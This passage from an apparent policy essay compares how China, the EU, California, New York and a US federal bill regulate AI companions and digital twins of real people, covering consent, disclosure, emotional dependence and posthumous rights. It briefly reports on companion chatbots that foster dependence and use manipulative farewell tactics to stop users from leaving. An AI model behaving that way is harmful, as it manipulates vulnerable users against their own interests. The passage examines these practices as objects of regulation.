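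Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users to the point of inducing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. It also forbids psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. The EU's AI Act has no comparable provisions, and a regulator using it would have to prove a specific kind of distortion and significant harm.

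Other duties are more concrete:

- Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and remind those who show signs of dependence with a pop-up or something equally noticeable.
- They must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.
- They must stop when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by prolonging the conversation.
- They must announce a closure in advance where possible, and let users copy and delete their chat history.

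The rule on leaving could apply to the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, such as hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say. The two-hour reminder is easier to avoid. Chen, who exchanged about 140 messages a day with her ex's replica, might never have seen it if she wrote in short sessions.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes that reminder as required only for users who show signs of dependence. The full text of the Measures requires it for continuous use by any user. The firm also thinks the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

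### Imitating relatives

The Measures are less strict about imitating relatives than an earlier draft. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes that draft, released in the last days of 2025, as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, an article on a Chinese legal site, notes that the draft would have barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives or specific acquaintances. The final text has no such ban and instead requires providers to guide older users towards healthy use, display clear risk warnings and respond to requests for help.

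The final rules forbid virtual relatives and virtual partners for minors. A 78-year-old widow may use a griefbot of her husband, which the draft rules would have prevented, but a provider may not offer a 17-year-old girl a griefbot of her dead father, even if her mother and therapist agree. The ban avoids an untested risk to the daughter, but it also denies her any help the griefbot might have given.

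Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider a user's mental state, which resembles Xu and colleagues' argument for looking at vulnerable situations instead of groups. Dong and Wang also want clearer definitions and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction could matter when one company supplies the LLM and another uses it to build a digital twin of someone's mother.

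The Measures have no specific rule on consent from the person a service imitates. Providers need lawful sources for their training data and may not generate content that infringes other people's rights, but the detailed protections for chat data apply to the user. Tom would have to rely on China's general laws on privacy, likeness and reputation. Unlike the GDPR, those laws give close relatives some rights on behalf of the dead.

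A separate draft, which China's internet regulator proposed in April 2026, would address consent more directly. It would bar anyone from using another person's personal information to create a digital human without consent, according to Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026). However, the definition quoted in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) requires a "virtual digital image" that simulates human appearance. A talking avatar of Tom would qualify, but a twin that only sends text might not. Digital Policy Alert, a regulatory tracker, lists the consultation as closed on 6 May and the responses as still under review.

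### How Chinese companies responded

The Measures let companies offer virtual partners to adults, but several large companies withdrew them. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that ByteDance directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app. The company moved the feature out of its main chatbot but stayed in the companion business.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". An industry observer they interviewed suggested that the motives were to avoid misuse of the agents and to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects. Doubao's size may also have been a factor. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Doubao has more than 300 million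 monthly users. A general chatbot that size would have to identify its underage users and keep virtual partners away from all of them, which is probably easier in a dedicated app.

The fines seem too small to explain the retreat. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. The maximum is 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Losing access to the market is a much greater threat to a large company. Regulators can order a service to close, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

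### Companion laws in California and New York

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which would include most emotional twins. If a reasonable user could think they were talking to a human, the operator must make clear that they aren't. Operators also need a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

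New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar safety protocol. Operators must also tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law prohibits fostering emotional dependence in an adult. Clara could talk to her mother's twin all night, see every reminder, and stop phoning her real mother without the company breaking either law. Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy and describes the American approach as procedural, meaning that it lets adults decide what relationships they want with AI and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. Working from China's draft, Xin says the Chinese approach assumes users are vulnerable and tries to protect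 their social ties. The American approach gives adults like the widow more freedom, but it relies on them to notice a dependence that may have changed what they want.

Neither companion law requires consent from the person a chatbot imitates. Both states have separate laws that protect people's names, voices and likenesses from commercial use, and this protection lasts for 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York. But the posthumous protection covers only people whose identity had commercial value, so it would help a film star's estate more than Ruth's.

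People can also sue under ordinary law. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company and Google in 2024 for negligence, product liability and deceptive practices, among other claims. Pasandi and Pasandi write that the parties disclosed a settlement in January 2026. A settlement creates no binding precedent, so it leaves open what a provider owes an emotionally dependent user.

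### Laws on copied voices and faces

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would add a federal right to the US rules. The bill would protect "the voice and visual likenesses of individuals" from digital replicas made without their consent, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June 2026. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a page by the adult-industry trade group Free Speech Coalition, records that the bill reached the Senate's calendar six days later. The Senate could then vote on it, but it had not become law.

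Under the bill, a licence would have to be in writing, specify the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. These terms are close to the layered consent that Bonagiri and colleagues propose. PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, adds that protection would continue for an initial ten years after death and could last up to 70. Unlike the existing state laws, the bill would give this right to everyone, which would make it valuable to Ruth's family.

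However, the bill covers how someone looks and sounds, not how they think or write. Tom might have a claim if a company gave his twin his cloned voice, but he probably wouldn't if the twin made the same invented confession of love only in text that imitated his style. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, also lists a provision that would override future state laws on digital replicas. If courts read that provision broadly, it could prevent a state from filling the gap.

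Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, though any adopted version may differ. The proposal would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, and the right would last for 50 years after death. It would again not cover a private text replica, which is neither published nor an imitation of appearance or voice.

### The rules compared

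The table is about twins of specific people, and its entries on consent concern the person whom the twin represents.

| Jurisdiction | Consent | Disclosure to the user | Dependence | Protection after death | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Consent or another legal basis; private use exempt | Required unless obvious | Only through bans on harmful manipulation | Left to member states | Italy acted against Replika in 2023 and fined its developer in 2025 |
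| China | Only under general law; a draft would require it for digital humans | Required, with extra reminders for dependent users | Providers may not induce it | Close relatives have some rights | Large companies withdrew features; regulators can fine or close services |
| California | Not in the companion law | Required if users could be misled | Break reminders for minors | 70 years for commercially valuable identities | Injured users can sue |
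| New York | Not in the companion law | At the start and every three hours | No specific ban | 40 years for commercially valuable identities | The attorney general can seek daily penalties |
| US federal bill (NO FAKES) | Required for voice and visual likeness | Not its subject | Not its subject | 10 years at first, 70 at most | None, as it was still a bill in June 2026 |

Disclosure is the most widely shared duty, although Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may do little to protect users.

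### Whether the law acts too late

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that these gaps have a common cause. Existing rules apply when an organisation processes data, makes a decision or lets software act. A cognitive twin may cause harm between these points, when someone first relies on its description of a person's mind.

Diego's case shows how existing law could fail to protect a patient. He signs a form that allows the clinic to use his records, so data protection law applies. His therapist then dismisses his objection to involving his family because his digital twin predicted it, and a week later she changes his treatment. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but a human makes this one. Rules for autonomous agents don't help because the twin takes no action. Diego loses his say when his therapist believes the prediction, which the law doesn't treat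 as a decision.

The same can happen without any formal decision. A manager may give Maya less independence because her twin's emails make her seem hesitant. A political campaign can test messages on a shadow twin without deciding anything about the person the twin models. Such tests resemble experiments on people, but Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a clinic can avoid needing an ethics board by calling its simulations treatment planning, and an employer can do the same by calling them workforce management.

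Pasandi and Pasandi found a related gap, in the coverage of relational ethics, when they compared seven governance instruments in March 2026: the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the AI4People framework, the OECD's AI principles, the IEEE's guidelines on ethical design, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and a composite of Google's and Microsoft's guidelines. On a scale from 0 (no engagement) to 1 (specific requirements), the instruments averaged 0.85 for risk management, 0.82 for bias and 0.78 for transparency, but only 0.08 for relational ethics.

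The last figure fits the argument that regulators treat most AI as a tool and neglect relationships with it, but it is weak evidence about the law. Pasandi and Pasandi chose the criteria to support their own framework, which also considers whether AI systems deserve moral concern. Only one of the seven instruments is a statute, and the comparison left out the Chinese, Californian and New York rules, which were written for companion services. The two coders agreed 91% of the time on whether an instrument addressed a criterion, so the scoring was fairly consistent, but that doesn't show the criteria were the right ones. The comparison also considered only relationships between users and AI, so an instrument that met every criterion might still not have helped Tom.

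### Stretching the law to fit

Courts could close part of the gap by reading existing law broadly. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that current legal tools help when a twin's harms look like privacy violations, automated decisions or manipulation. The EU's Court of Justice went further than their argument suggests in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan. By analogy, if Diego's therapist draws strongly on his twin's prediction, the prediction itself might count as an automated decision, and Article 22 would apply before she changed his treatment.

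Applying existing law avoids having to define what counts as relying on a claim about someone's mind. A broad new rule could cover even a teacher's note that a pupil seems anxious, or one person's guess that another is angry. Courts can instead look at who relied on what, and what happened as a result. They could also use the GDPR's accuracy principle against a clinic that records a patient's unreliable transport as low motivation.

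The analogy is limited because a lender that follows a score leaves a record, while a therapist may not realise how far a prediction has changed the way she listens to Diego. To win in court, he would have to find out about the twin, suspect that it mattered and obtain evidence of how she used it. Any ruling would also come after the event, when it may be too late to repair his relationship with his family.

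A specific duty on institutions would therefore be useful, because their reliance on a simulation is easiest to define. A clinic could be required to tell Diego before anyone uses a simulation of him in his care, and to record what the simulation predicted and how he replied. Diego could then object before his therapist made up her mind, and a court could later examine the record. The same duty would be much harder to justify for Nadia, who would have to notify Tom each time she asked her own computer what he might say.
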